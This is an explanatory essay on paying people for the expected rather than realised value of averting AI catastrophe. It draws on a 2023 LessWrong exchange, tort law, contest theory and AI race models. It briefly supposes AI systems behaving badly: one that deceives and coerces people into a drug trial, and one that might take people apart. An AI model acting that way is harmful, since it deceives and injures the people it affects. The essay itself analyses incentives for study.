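# Rewarding people for the expected value of saving the world, not for the result

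## What is the idea, and where does it come from?

An expected-value reward is a proposed reward for people who help humanity survive a great danger, such as the arrival of AI systems far more capable than any person. Once the danger had passed, the survivors would give each of these people a share of resources based on how much good their action could reasonably have been expected to do at the time, regardless of the outcome. Rewarding people for results works well enough for most things, but not where failure would kill everybody, because survivors would reward a gamble that succeeded and nobody would be left to penalize one that failed. A person who expects to be rewarded for results therefore has a private reason to take risks that everyone else would want them to refuse.

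### Expected value, baselines and the two kinds of reward

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella, and that decision is not a mistake even if the day stays dry.

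The same entry then changes the numbers but keeps the walker's order of preference. Carrying the umbrella is now worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking dry and unburdened 8. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected value of 4.4, which makes it the better choice. The calculation therefore depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, as well as on how the outcomes rank. This is a difficulty when one of the outcomes is the end of humanity, because somebody has to assign a number to how bad that would be.

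Expected social value is an average of this kind over the good and harm an action might do to everyone, compared with a baseline of what would otherwise have happened. Evaluators of aid programmes call the baseline the counterfactual, which the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines as the situation that might have arisen without the intervention. An impressive deed can have very little value relative to the baseline, for instance if a neighbour was about to do the same thing the next morning.

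Suppose an old sea wall has a 20% chance of failing this winter, and its failure would drown 100 people. An engineer strengthens it and cuts the chance to 5%. Expected deaths fall from 20 to 5, so the expected social value of her work is 15 lives. Her realised contribution, the good her work turns out to do, will be either 100 lives or none. There is a 15% chance of a storm that would have broken the old wall but does not break the new one, in which case she saves 100 people. If the winter is milder, or a storm is strong enough to break even the new wall, she saves nobody.

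A results-based reward is proportional to realised contribution, so the engineer has a 15% chance of a large payment and otherwise gets nothing. An expected-value reward is proportional to expected social value, so she receives the same moderate sum whatever the weather. Over many engineers and many winters the two rules cost about the same, and a town might reasonably prefer the results-based one, since deaths and broken walls are easier to count than probabilities. But the two rules agree on average only if someone survives in every case to settle the payments. Suppose another engineer takes a shortcut that weakens the wall. Under a results-based rule, he should be charged in the winters when the wall fails, but nobody can charge him if the failure drowns the whole town, including him.

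The Latin phrase ex ante means judged on what could be known before the outcome, and ex post means judged after the outcome is known. Conceptually's *Ex Ante and Ex Post* gives the example of a lottery ticket, which is a bad purchase ex ante because it loses money on average, but a good one ex post if it wins. Lawyers use the terms a little differently. In Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2003), a glossary for law students, the ex post questions are about who acted badly and whose rights were violated, while the ex ante question is how a rule will affect people's future conduct.

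Survivors pay an expected-value reward after the event, unlike a grant, which the recipient gets in advance. They base the amount on what people could have known before the event, and they pay it so that people will have behaved better in the first place.

### The exchange of 2023

The proposal in this form comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum whose topics include AI and decision theory. On 8 September 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted what he labelled "random philosophical musings" about how humanity should divide its resources if advanced AI goes well. He thought the right answer in practice was to ask the AI, which in that case would be far more capable than people and would want what is good for them. But he raised the question because the division people expect already affects what they do. Someone who expects ownership of AI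 to determine the division, for example, has a reason to try to own AI. The eventual division can influence people's actions in this way only if they predict it, so Hubinger wanted them to think about it beforehand.

Hubinger considered four ways of dividing resources. One is to divide them according to what people already control, especially AI systems, which is roughly what happens if ordinary capitalism continues. (In a harsher version, each party gets what it could win in a fight.) Hubinger thought this would be a moral catastrophe if the people who ended up with the resources did nothing good with them. He also disliked that, in the meantime, it draws effort away from making AI safe and towards gaining control of it.

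One possible correction is to give everyone now living an equal share. Hubinger objected that this would make whoever is alive at the time oligarchs over everyone born later, and might freeze present values. It would also give people an odd motive to spread their ideals as widely as possible before the division, and to bring as many like-minded people into existence as they can. Another participant in the thread still preferred equal shares.

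Hubinger came closest to endorsing a plan in which the AI keeps control of everything and directs resources to wherever they do most good, with no special regard for people who already exist. He thought this would give nobody a reason to behave badly now, but objected that it would give nobody a reason to behave well either and that living people might never agree to it. This assessment may be too generous because, as Joe Collman pointed out in the thread, an AI with no special regard for existing people might decide that the best use of them is to take them apart. Anyone who expected that would have a strong incentive to stop the plan, or to enjoy the time remaining.

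The remaining option is division in proportion to the social value that people created in the past, as assessed afterwards. Hubinger named this option after impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a good work, and wrote that it "obviously creates the best incentives for current agents". He worried that people who did great good before the division might not do any good with what they receive. He ended up favouring some combination of this option and the AI-run plan. He thought that readers who cared about their own future wealth should focus more on the social value they create than on amassing resources or counting on an equal share.

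Hubinger also advised those readers to consider only the futures in which they survive when working out what they might receive, since resources are no use to the dead. He added that anyone who thinks death is likely should, even for selfish reasons, want to make it less likely before worrying about shares. But this restrains people only as much as they fear dying, and some will accept a good deal of danger for a large enough prize.

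Collman's reply, dated 14 October 2023, was about such people. He called the claim about best incentives "badly mistaken", unless he had misunderstood it. He wrote that a rule in this spirit would have to be based on expected social value rather than actual contributions, because in the cases where everyone dies "we don't get to award negative points". He imagined a selfish person who can choose either a 10% chance of saving the world personally or a 15% chance that someone else saves it, with everyone doomed otherwise. Paying for actual contributions would tempt that person to choose the 10% chance.

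Further down the thread he said the assessment should rest on the expected value that a person's beliefs justified, given the information they had and the valid arguments they could have made from it. He wanted no extra credit for overconfidence. Otherwise, the people most certain of their own plans would earn the most.

That is more or less the whole explicit proposal. It is a short forum exchange, with no formal model and no procedure for making the assessments. Most of the relevant arguments come from work in economics, law and philosophy that was usually about something else.

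The question that started the exchange came up again in a 2026 forum post, *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*. The post criticizes the ending of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the arrival of advanced AI goes well. According to the post, the scenario includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically, while fortunes made before advanced AI still turn into permanent holdings in space. The critic accepts Hubinger's premise that expectations about the division affect how people act now, and notes that the scenario's writers accept it too. But the critic doubts that the 10% would help, because people who fear permanent poverty will pile up wealth before they will be good and hope for a prize, and because a reward for altruism invites them to chase whatever the assessors measure. "Behaved altruistically" is also vague, since it could refer to good intentions,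 good odds or good results. Collman's objection applies only to rewarding results.

### The same problem in law and philosophy

The closest idea to Collman's is in the law of damages, where the aim is to charge for harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that no court could enforce a judgment for a true AI catastrophe, because the award would bankrupt the company or the disaster would be so large that the courts had stopped working. He proposes charging for the risk when something smaller goes wrong and shows how much worse it could have been.

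He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant should collect a further $20 million in punitive damages.

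The $2 billion measures the risk as it stood before the accident, though a jury calculates it afterwards. This is very close to what Collman wants from the survivors. Weil admits that estimating such a risk is hard, but he replies that every policy for reducing risk needs an estimate of this kind, at least implicitly, and that a jury which has seen how a system failed knows more than a regulator did beforehand. The second point applies poorly to rewards for saving the world, because the survivors of a gamble that paid off may have only a success to examine, whereas Weil's jury has an accident.

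Legal scholars also disagree about when the government should apply incentives. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, by a law professor at Georgetown University, contrasts research grants with patents, which pay only once an invention is on the market, and corrective taxes with damages awarded after an injury. With perfect information, fully rational people, and complete markets for credit or insurance, the timing would make no difference. Earlier writers mostly preferred to wait, because the government knows more afterwards. The professor argues that waiting can have serious drawbacks, especially when the firms doing the harm have limited liability and so cannot lose more than they own. Extinction looks like the extreme case, because the person responsible could not pay damages and nobody would be left to receive them.

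Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether an act's rightness depends on its actual or its expected consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences decide what is right, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this but add that she was not to blame. Others take it as a reason to judge acts by the consequences one could have expected.

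Nobody has to settle that dispute to choose a reward rule. Someone can believe that Alice's act was wrong given how things turned out and still want to pay people like her for buying the ticket, because the payment is meant to influence what people do when they cannot foresee the crash. *Moral Luck*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on judging people for things they did not control, describes a view on which a successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed one is not, yet both may be equally blameworthy. In those terms, a results-based reward matches what a person is responsible for, and an expected-value reward comes closer to matching how much credit they deserve.

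The word "expected" still leaves open whose expectations count. The entry on consequentialism also uses a family to illustrate this. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he isn't paying attention. His young son Don gives rotten meat to his little sister without knowing that it can make people sick. Neither foresaw the harm, though Bob easily could have. Collman's standard, based on what a person's own information could justify, would hold the harm against Bob and excuse Don. A stricter standard, based on the best knowledge anyone had at the time, would hold it against both of them and give people a reason to seek out that knowledge.

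## Why can results not settle the rewards?

To make Collman's example concrete, suppose the head of an AI company can launch her own system now, with a 10% chance of saving the world, or stand aside for a more careful rival, who has a 15% chance. In either case, failure means extinction. Everyone else would prefer her to stand aside, because they would be one and a half times as likely to survive. But she may prefer to launch if she expects the survivors to reward whoever saved them.

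### How large the reward has to be

Collman gave the probabilities and left it there, but a little algebra that he didn't include shows how large a reward would tempt her. Let s be what ordinary survival is worth to her, counting death as zero, and let W be the extra worth of a saviour's reward. Both stand for how much she cares about these things, so W is not a sum of money, and it could include fame or control over what happens next. Launching is worth 0.10 × (s + W) to her and standing aside is worth 0.15 × s. If she is selfish, she launches when

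0.10 × (s + W) > 0.15 × s,

which simplifies to W > 0.5 × s. In other words, she accepts the worse odds if the reward would make being alive more than half as good again.

For other odds, write pA for the chance of survival if she launches and pB for the chance if she stands aside. She launches when

W/s > (pB − pA)/pA.

Suppose the danger is much smaller, and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if she stands aside and a 90% chance if she launches. Launching still lowers everyone else's chance of survival by five percentage points, or 400 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. But the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056, so a reward worth one-eighteenth as much as her life is now enough to tempt her. Her own expected loss from launching is 0.05 × s in both cases, but she is nine times as likely to collect the reward. Rewards for results are therefore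 most tempting when the gamble will probably succeed, even though a failure would be just as bad.

### The charges that nobody can collect

The survivors might hope to avoid this by measuring contributions carefully. The right baseline for the company head is the 15% chance of survival the world would have had if she had stood aside. If humanity's survival counts as 1 and its extinction as 0, a successful launch leaves the world 0.85 better off than that baseline, and a failed one leaves it 0.15 worse off. Collman didn't do this calculation either, but it makes his remark about negative points precise.

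| Result of launching | Chance | Contribution against the baseline | Chance × contribution | Can anyone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She saves the world | 10% | +0.85 | +0.085 | Yes |
| Everyone dies | 90% | −0.15 | −0.135 | No |
| Total | 100% | | −0.05 | Only the +0.085 |

The total of −0.05 is the five percentage points by which she lowered humanity's chances. If somebody could collect the charges as well as pay the rewards, she would lose on average by launching and earn zero by standing aside. But the charges fall due only when nobody is left to collect them, so she can expect 0.085 from the survivors for launching and zero for standing aside. Paying at a lower rate doesn't change which choice earns her more, since any fraction of 0.085 is more than zero.

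Ordinary accountability works because someone usually survives a failure and can penalize whoever caused it. Suppose a hundred islands each faced a separate danger, with these same odds, and on each island someone like the company head chose to launch. About 10 islands would survive, where 15 would have survived if nobody had launched. The 10 successes would earn 8.5 in total and the 90 failures would owe 13.5. If those who failed had left property on other islands, the survivors there could seize it, and the net charge of 5 would match the five extra islands lost. When the danger is to the whole planet, a failure leaves no survivors to collect what is owed.

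If the two projects succeed or fail independently, the totals are the same whether an assessor uses the average of 15% as the baseline or applies the stricter test of whether the rival would have succeeded on this particular occasion. Using the average is therefore not unfair to the results-based rule. The company head has an 8.5% chance of saving a world that the rival would have lost, and a 13.5% chance of losing a world that the rival would have saved. In the remaining cases her decision doesn't affect the outcome.

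But the projects may not be independent. Anything that would defeat the rival might also defeat her. In that case she never saves a world that would otherwise have been lost, and an assessor who knew this would pay her nothing even if she succeeded. Good enough knowledge of what would have happened could remove the temptation in some cases, but the survivors would need to know that the rival would have succeeded, even though the rival never got to try.

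### The gambler dies too

The company head would die along with everyone else, which gives her a reason to be careful, and the threshold already takes this into account. Her fear of death is the only thing in the formula that holds her back, so if s were zero, any reward would persuade her to launch.

She does have to take her own death into account. If she follows Hubinger's advice and considers only the futures in which she survives, launching always looks better than standing aside, even if her system has one chance in a million of working, because she gets s + W instead of s. Hubinger also advised making death less likely first, and someone who forgets that will take any gamble.

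Her death is also a very small part of the harm, since humanity loses 8 billion lives and everyone who might have been born later. The forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater ones. So the reply has to be that she values her own life too much for the reward to compete, since her interests are not the same as everyone else's.

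This is plausible if the reward is wealth and she soon has more than she can enjoy. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth, and found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. He began with a typical American estimate of the value of life, about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. This makes a year of life worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person.

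Jones then tried several standard formulas for how well-being rises with consumption. In one of them, a year in which someone consumes c times today's average is worth 7 − 1/c. An ordinary year is therefore worth 6, and no amount of luxury can make a year worth more than 7. Jones was studying the choices of a whole society, but the same formula can describe the company head. If ordinary survival means living as people do today, her reward can never be worth more than one-sixth of s. That is well below the threshold of one-half, so no fortune could persuade her to launch in Collman's example.

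The same person would launch for a fairly small reward in the safer example, where launching lowers the chance of survival from 95% to 90%. A 50% increase in her consumption would be enough, since 0.90 × (7 − 1/1.5) and 0.95 × 6 are both 5.7. Quickly diminishing returns to wealth therefore deter desperate gambles much better than they deter moderately reckless ones.

Jones also tried a logarithmic formula, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With this formula, the company head would launch even in Collman's example if she expected to consume more than about 20 times as much as an ordinary survivor. The choice of formula matters just as much for whole societies. In one of Jones's examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. With the logarithmic formula, the best policy is to run the AI until consumption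 has risen 55-fold, at a total risk of one in three. With the 7 − 1/c formula, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found an even larger difference when they asked what chance of immediate extinction a planner acting for all of humanity would accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The answer was about 45% with a logarithmic formula and a discount rate of 3%, but 0.28% with somewhat faster diminishing returns. (Their text prints this as 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a probability.) Both papers regard the faster diminishing returns as more realistic, and Growiec and Prettner support this with estimates of individuals' aversion to risk. This favours the reply if the company head is typical.

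The reply is even stronger if survival would make everyone rich. If ordinary survivors consume ten times as much as people do today, the 7 − 1/c formula values ordinary survival at 6.9 a year. Even infinite wealth could improve on that by only about 1.4%, which is too little to make her launch in either example.

But some rewards don't lose their value so quickly. Jones found that if AI also halved the death rate, a society using the 7 − 1/c formula would accept a 29% risk of extinction instead of 4.9%, because extra years of life directly make up for the risk of losing one's life. Longer lives for every survivor would only give the company head more to lose by launching. But if the saviour alone got a second lifetime, and she cared about later years as much as earlier ones, W would roughly equal s and she would launch.

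### What people would risk for glory

Surveys disagree about how many athletes would trade years of their lives for glory. Between 1982 and 1995, Goldman repeatedly asked elite athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed an Olympic gold medal but killed them five years later. About half reportedly said yes. Later surveys found far lower rates. Connor, Woolf and Mazanov, in *Would they dope?*, put the question to 212 athletes at a track and field meeting in Canada, and only 2 accepted. When the drug was described as legal, 13 did. Dyer and Richardson (2026), in *Dying to be successful?*, asked 366 cyclists who race online about eight versions of the bargain, some of which offered money instead of sporting success, and no version attracted more than 2.8% of them.

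Certain death is much worse than what the company head would face, however. In *Trading Health Risks for Glory*, González, Johnson and colleagues (2018) asked 2,888 athletes in the United States about a drug that guaranteed gold and carried only some risk of a fatal heart problem. They estimated that athletes were as likely to accept the drug as to refuse it when the risk was, on average, between 7% and 14%, depending on rank and sport. Elite athletes were generally the most willing to accept it.

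To compare these figures with the company head's choice, we can work out what share of her chance of survival she gives up by launching. In Collman's example, launching cuts that chance from 15% to 10%, which is like taking a drug with a one-in-three risk of death. Most of the athletes would presumably refuse that. In the safer example, launching cuts it from 95% to 90%, which is like taking a drug with a risk of about 5%. Many of the athletes would accept that for a gold medal.

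All of these athletes were answering hypothetical questions. They also had less to lose than the company head, because their family and friends would survive them, while hers would die with her. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because a population can replace individuals who die. Someone who loves her children will probably be more careful than these surveys suggest.

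However, one gambler is enough to endanger everyone, even if the average athlete would refuse. In the survey by Connor and colleagues, just under 1% of athletes said they would accept certain death in exchange for an illegal drug and a medal. If 100 people could each take a gamble like option A, and each independently had a 1% chance of being willing to, the chance that at least one would be willing is about 63%. The people who get to choose may also be more willing to gamble than most. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and think that their public appearances and careers suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". This is an impression rather than a measurement, but cautious people seem unlikely to be the ones who reach such positions.

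### When the fear of death is not enough

Great ambition is the clearest case, because diminishing returns to wealth don't restrain someone who wants to decide what happens to the world. Suppose the company head thinks a future run by her rival would be worth only 60% as much as one she could shape herself. Launching is then worth 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 to her and standing aside is worth 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09, so she launches. She need not be selfish in the usual sense, as she may sincerely believe her ideals are best for everyone. Collman noted that the temptation grows as a person's wishes diverge from those of most people. In his example, launching becomes the better choice for her when the rival's future seems less than two-thirds as good as her own.

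A large reward for the saviour makes this worse, because it gives the winner more to decide. An extreme example is someone who cares only about how much of the universe is used in accordance with his ideals, and who values each additional part as much as the last. If the saviour gets 1% of all resources and an ordinary survivor gets one eight-billionth, the saviour's share is 80 million times as large. This person would rather launch with a 2 in a billion chance of success than let a rival launch with a 15% chance. Few people are like this, but the example shows that the risk of dying does little to deter someone who wants something on a large enough scale.

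Overconfidence can do as much damage with a much smaller reward, because the company head acts on the probabilities she believes. If she thinks her system has a 14% chance of working when the real figure is 10%, her threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.01/0.14, or about 0.07. If she thinks it has a 20% chance, she will launch without any reward and believe that launching benefits everyone. Her fear of death doesn't correct the mistake, because she has underestimated the danger.

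A belief that doom is likely anyway can also weaken the deterrent, but only if it lowers her confidence in the rival project relative to her own. If she halves both probabilities, to 5% and 7.5%, the threshold is still a reward worth half her life. If she instead keeps her own project's chance at 10% and lowers her rival's to 11%, a reward worth a tenth of her life is enough. Someone who thinks every other project is hopeless may need no reward at all.

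Something similar happens if the alternative would come too late for her. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that people alive today may do well to accept even a high probability of catastrophe. He was considering the interests of existing people in general, not those of one person seeking a reward. But suppose the rival's project would take 30 years and the company head has only an even chance of living that long. Her chance of benefiting from it is 7.5%, which is less than the 10% she gets by launching. She therefore has a personal reason to launch now rather than wait for the safer project, and the prospect of a reward for saving the world strengthens it.

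### An equal bonus for every survivor

The temptation comes from rewarding people for individual credit, and would disappear if every survivor got the same reward. Suppose every survivor gets a bonus worth E, no matter who saved the world. Launching is then worth 0.10 × (s + E) to the company head and standing aside is worth 0.15 × (s + E), so she stands aside however large the bonus is, provided that she is selfish and estimates the odds correctly. Offering the bonus alongside a saviour's reward also helps, because she has more to lose. She would then launch only if W were greater than half of s + E, so a bonus worth as much to her as ordinary survival would double the reward needed to tempt her.

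An advantage of the equal division that Hubinger rejected is that it gives nobody a selfish reason to prefer saving the world themselves over having somebody else save it.

The drawback of paying everyone a bonus if humanity survives is that it gives nobody much reason to help. People receive the bonus whether or not they helped, so it affects their behaviour only to the extent that they can change the odds of survival themselves. Suppose a programmer could reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million by giving up $50,000 in salary to work on safety. If she values her life at $10 million, the figure Jones uses, the reduction is worth $10 to her. A bonus as valuable as her life raises this to $20. Yet if all 8 billion people valued their lives as highly, the reduction would be worth $80 billion to them in total. She might still take the job because she cares about other people, but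 the bonus would hardly affect her decision.

A personal reward would affect the programmer's decision much more, because she gets it only if she does the work. If she thinks humanity has a 15% chance of surviving, a promise of about $333,000 from the survivors would make up for her lost salary on average. This is about 3% of the value she puts on her life. If the company head estimates the odds correctly, a reward that small would not tempt her to launch in either example. Small payments for individual credit can therefore encourage useful work without encouraging desperate gambles, which is one argument for capping them. But if the survivors judge by results alone, they will pay the programmer just as readily for work that made extinction more likely, as long as humanity survives anyway.

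## Do people take more risk when failure costs them little?

The company head collects the whole reward if she succeeds, but loses only her own life if she fails, while everyone else loses theirs. Economists have long studied milder versions of this arrangement, in which someone collects the gains from a gamble but other people bear any losses beyond a limit. Most of their models predict that people in this position will take too much risk. The models differ on whether the prospect of being ruined too is enough to stop the gambler.

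### Gambling with borrowed money

Limited liability means a company's owners can lose what they invested in it but don't have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million, and its owner must choose between two projects that cost the same. The first will certainly bring in $110 million. The second has an even chance of bringing in $200 million or nothing.

| Project | Average total | Average for the owner | Average for the lenders |
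|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $110 million | $110 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| $200 million or nothing | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The second project is worse overall, but it pays the owner five times as much. If it succeeds, he repays the lenders and keeps $100 million. If it fails, he walks away and the lenders get nothing.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why nobody runs a large company on $10,000 of their own money and a $100 million loan. They compared this owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a tiny stake. They showed that an owner who has already sold bonds can gain by switching to a riskier project with the same average return, and sometimes even one with a lower return.

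If lenders expect the owner to choose the second project, however, they will pay at most about $50 million for his promise to repay $100 million. As Jensen and Meckling pointed out, the owner then bears the cost of his own incentive to take the riskier project. He therefore has a reason to accept restrictions in the loan contract, or to pay for an audit that reassures the lenders. But the people whom the company head endangers never agreed to share her risk, so they cannot charge her more for it or insist on the safer project.

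### Harm too large to pay for

Accident victims are usually in the same position, because they have no contract with the person who harms them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied what happens when that person cannot pay for all the harm. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 in harm like one that causes $30,000, since a court can take only $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

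In his model, taking care costs x and reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause harm L, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × L. But someone who has assets of only y, and who cares only about average losses, will minimize x + p(x) × y instead. When y is small enough, this person takes no care.

Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But someone who must pay for any accident and has only $30,000 can lose no more than that. The precaution saves them 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so they will skip it. Only people with more than $50,000 will take it.

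Shavell found that a negligence rule works better, because people who have taken proper care owe nothing even if an accident happens. Under this rule, the person with $30,000 faces an expected penalty of $3,000 for skipping the precaution and none for taking it, so the precaution is worth its $2,500 cost, as it is for anyone with more than $25,000. So people who could not pay for the whole harm take more care when they are judged on their conduct as well as the result.

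A negligence rule wouldn't restrain the company head, because a court could charge her only after the accident. An expected-value reward also depends on conduct, but the survivors can pay it after a success.

### Contests that pay only the winner

A reward for whoever saves the world resembles the prize in a contest where second place earns nothing. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models such a contest on casino tournaments. Each player starts with the same number of chips and plays a gamble that usually loses a little on average. Players can stop at any time but must stop if they run out of chips, and they cannot see their rivals' progress. Whoever stops with the most chips wins the prize. The chips have no other value, so finishing just behind the winner is no better than going bankrupt.

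If everyone else stopped immediately with 100 chips, the remaining player could keep gambling until she had either slightly more than 100 chips or none, and would almost certainly win. Since everyone knows this, nobody can safely stop immediately. In equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best response to the others', they all keep gambling even though the gamble loses on average.

Players can lose more in total on a gamble that loses less per minute. If two players have 100 chips each and the gamble's result over one minute has a standard deviation of one chip, an average loss of 0.1 chips a minute leads to an average total loss of 1.5 chips per player, according to Seel and Strack's formula. If the gamble loses only 0.01 chips a minute, the average total rises to 8.6 chips, because players continue for about 14 hours instead of 15 minutes. At 0.001 chips a minute, it falls back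 to 2.8 chips. The company head's choice works differently, but a gamble that will probably succeed is still more tempting than a desperate one.

Players who start behind take larger risks. In Seel and Strack's model, the weaker of two players first gambles until she either catches up or loses everything. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) similarly argues that large rewards and long odds encourage risk-taking in competition generally, particularly by weaker competitors, and gives fund managers as an example. If this holds for AI companies, the least capable ones have the most reason to be reckless.

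Players gamble less when the prize is shared. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2022) extends the model to contests that also reward lower ranks. In one example, three players start with 100 chips each and the gamble is fair. Players sometimes continue until they have 300 chips if only the winner gets a prize, but nobody continues beyond 150 if the top two share it equally. When the gamble loses chips on average, more equal prizes make players stop sooner and lose less.

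But Nutz and Zhang also proved that giving everything to the winner always produces the highest average top score, even if the gamble is unfavourable. In the example with three players, the top score averages 180 chips when the winner takes all and 135 when the top two share. This favours rewarding results in some kinds of work. If a hundred teams are looking for a way to make AI safe, and failure wastes only their own time, humanity needs just one good answer and may want them all to try long shots. But everyone's survival depends on the worst team if each one can launch a dangerous system.

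Allowing contestants to gamble can also increase both their effort and their earnings, according to a model by Ryvkin et al. (2022) in another paper called *Gambling in Contests*. Contestants in the model choose how hard to work as well as how much risk to take. But a bad gamble lowers only the gambler's own result and doesn't destroy the prize for everyone else.

### A race with a shared disaster

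*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams take more risk when they have less to lose from failure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

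In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A reward for saving the world creates enmity in this sense even without hatred. If ordinary survival is worth s and the saviour gets an extra W, then e = W/(s + W), so e is 0.5 when the reward is worth as much as ordinary survival.

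In the simplest version, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level, k, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount, d. This raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth k × e to the team, so it gains d × k × e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it d/n. The gain and the loss balance when

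k = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the second team. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in their capabilities. This isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is no higher than that gap divided by e. With e at 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

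The chances of disaster below come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1, so that dropping all precautions can make up for any difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

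More enmity always increases the danger in this model, and complete ignorance is always safest. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but can reduce it when capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, when the importance of capability (μ) is 4, enmity (e) is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

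These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the right value of μ. But they show that racing teams can accept a large chance of disaster even though it would leave everyone with nothing, including the team that caused it.

### Would a worse disaster deter the racers?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a worse disaster might not make racers slow down. Tan's model is about when to deploy a technology, but a simpler version shows the reasoning. Suppose two racers each have a system with the same chance q of causing a catastrophe in which each of them would lose D. The first to launch successfully wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. A racer who launches can expect (1 − q) × V − q × D. If she lets her rival launch instead, she can expect −q × D. The difference is (1 − q) × V, which doesn't depend on D, so a worse catastrophe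 doesn't make either racer more reluctant to launch.

This works only because the rival is certain to launch something equally dangerous. If the rival's system has a smaller chance r of causing a catastrophe, the difference becomes

(1 − q) × V − (q − r) × D,

and D matters again. With Collman's chances of survival, q is 0.90 and r is 0.85, so launching is better only if V is more than half of D. This is the same threshold as before, with D as the value of the company head's life. Tan's argument is therefore strongest for racers who see no safer alternative, whether or not they are right about that.

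Rivals who can respond to each other may also do better than Tan suggests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is high enough, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

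In one of their examples from this middle range, the leading firm would earn 0.3396 times its initial profits by slowing down until its rival caught up, and 0.3448 times by racing, so it races if it expects the rival to race either way. But if the rival would also slow down after catching up, both firms could settle into a safe pace.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also uses a two-player model, in which a player who races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. In one case, the players are evenly matched, a catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and racing guarantees victory over a rival who pauses. If both pause, each can expect 1 minus half the winner's advantage. A player who breaks the pause can expect 0.85, so breaking it is better only if the advantage is greater than 0.3. But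 if the other player is already racing, it is always better to race too.

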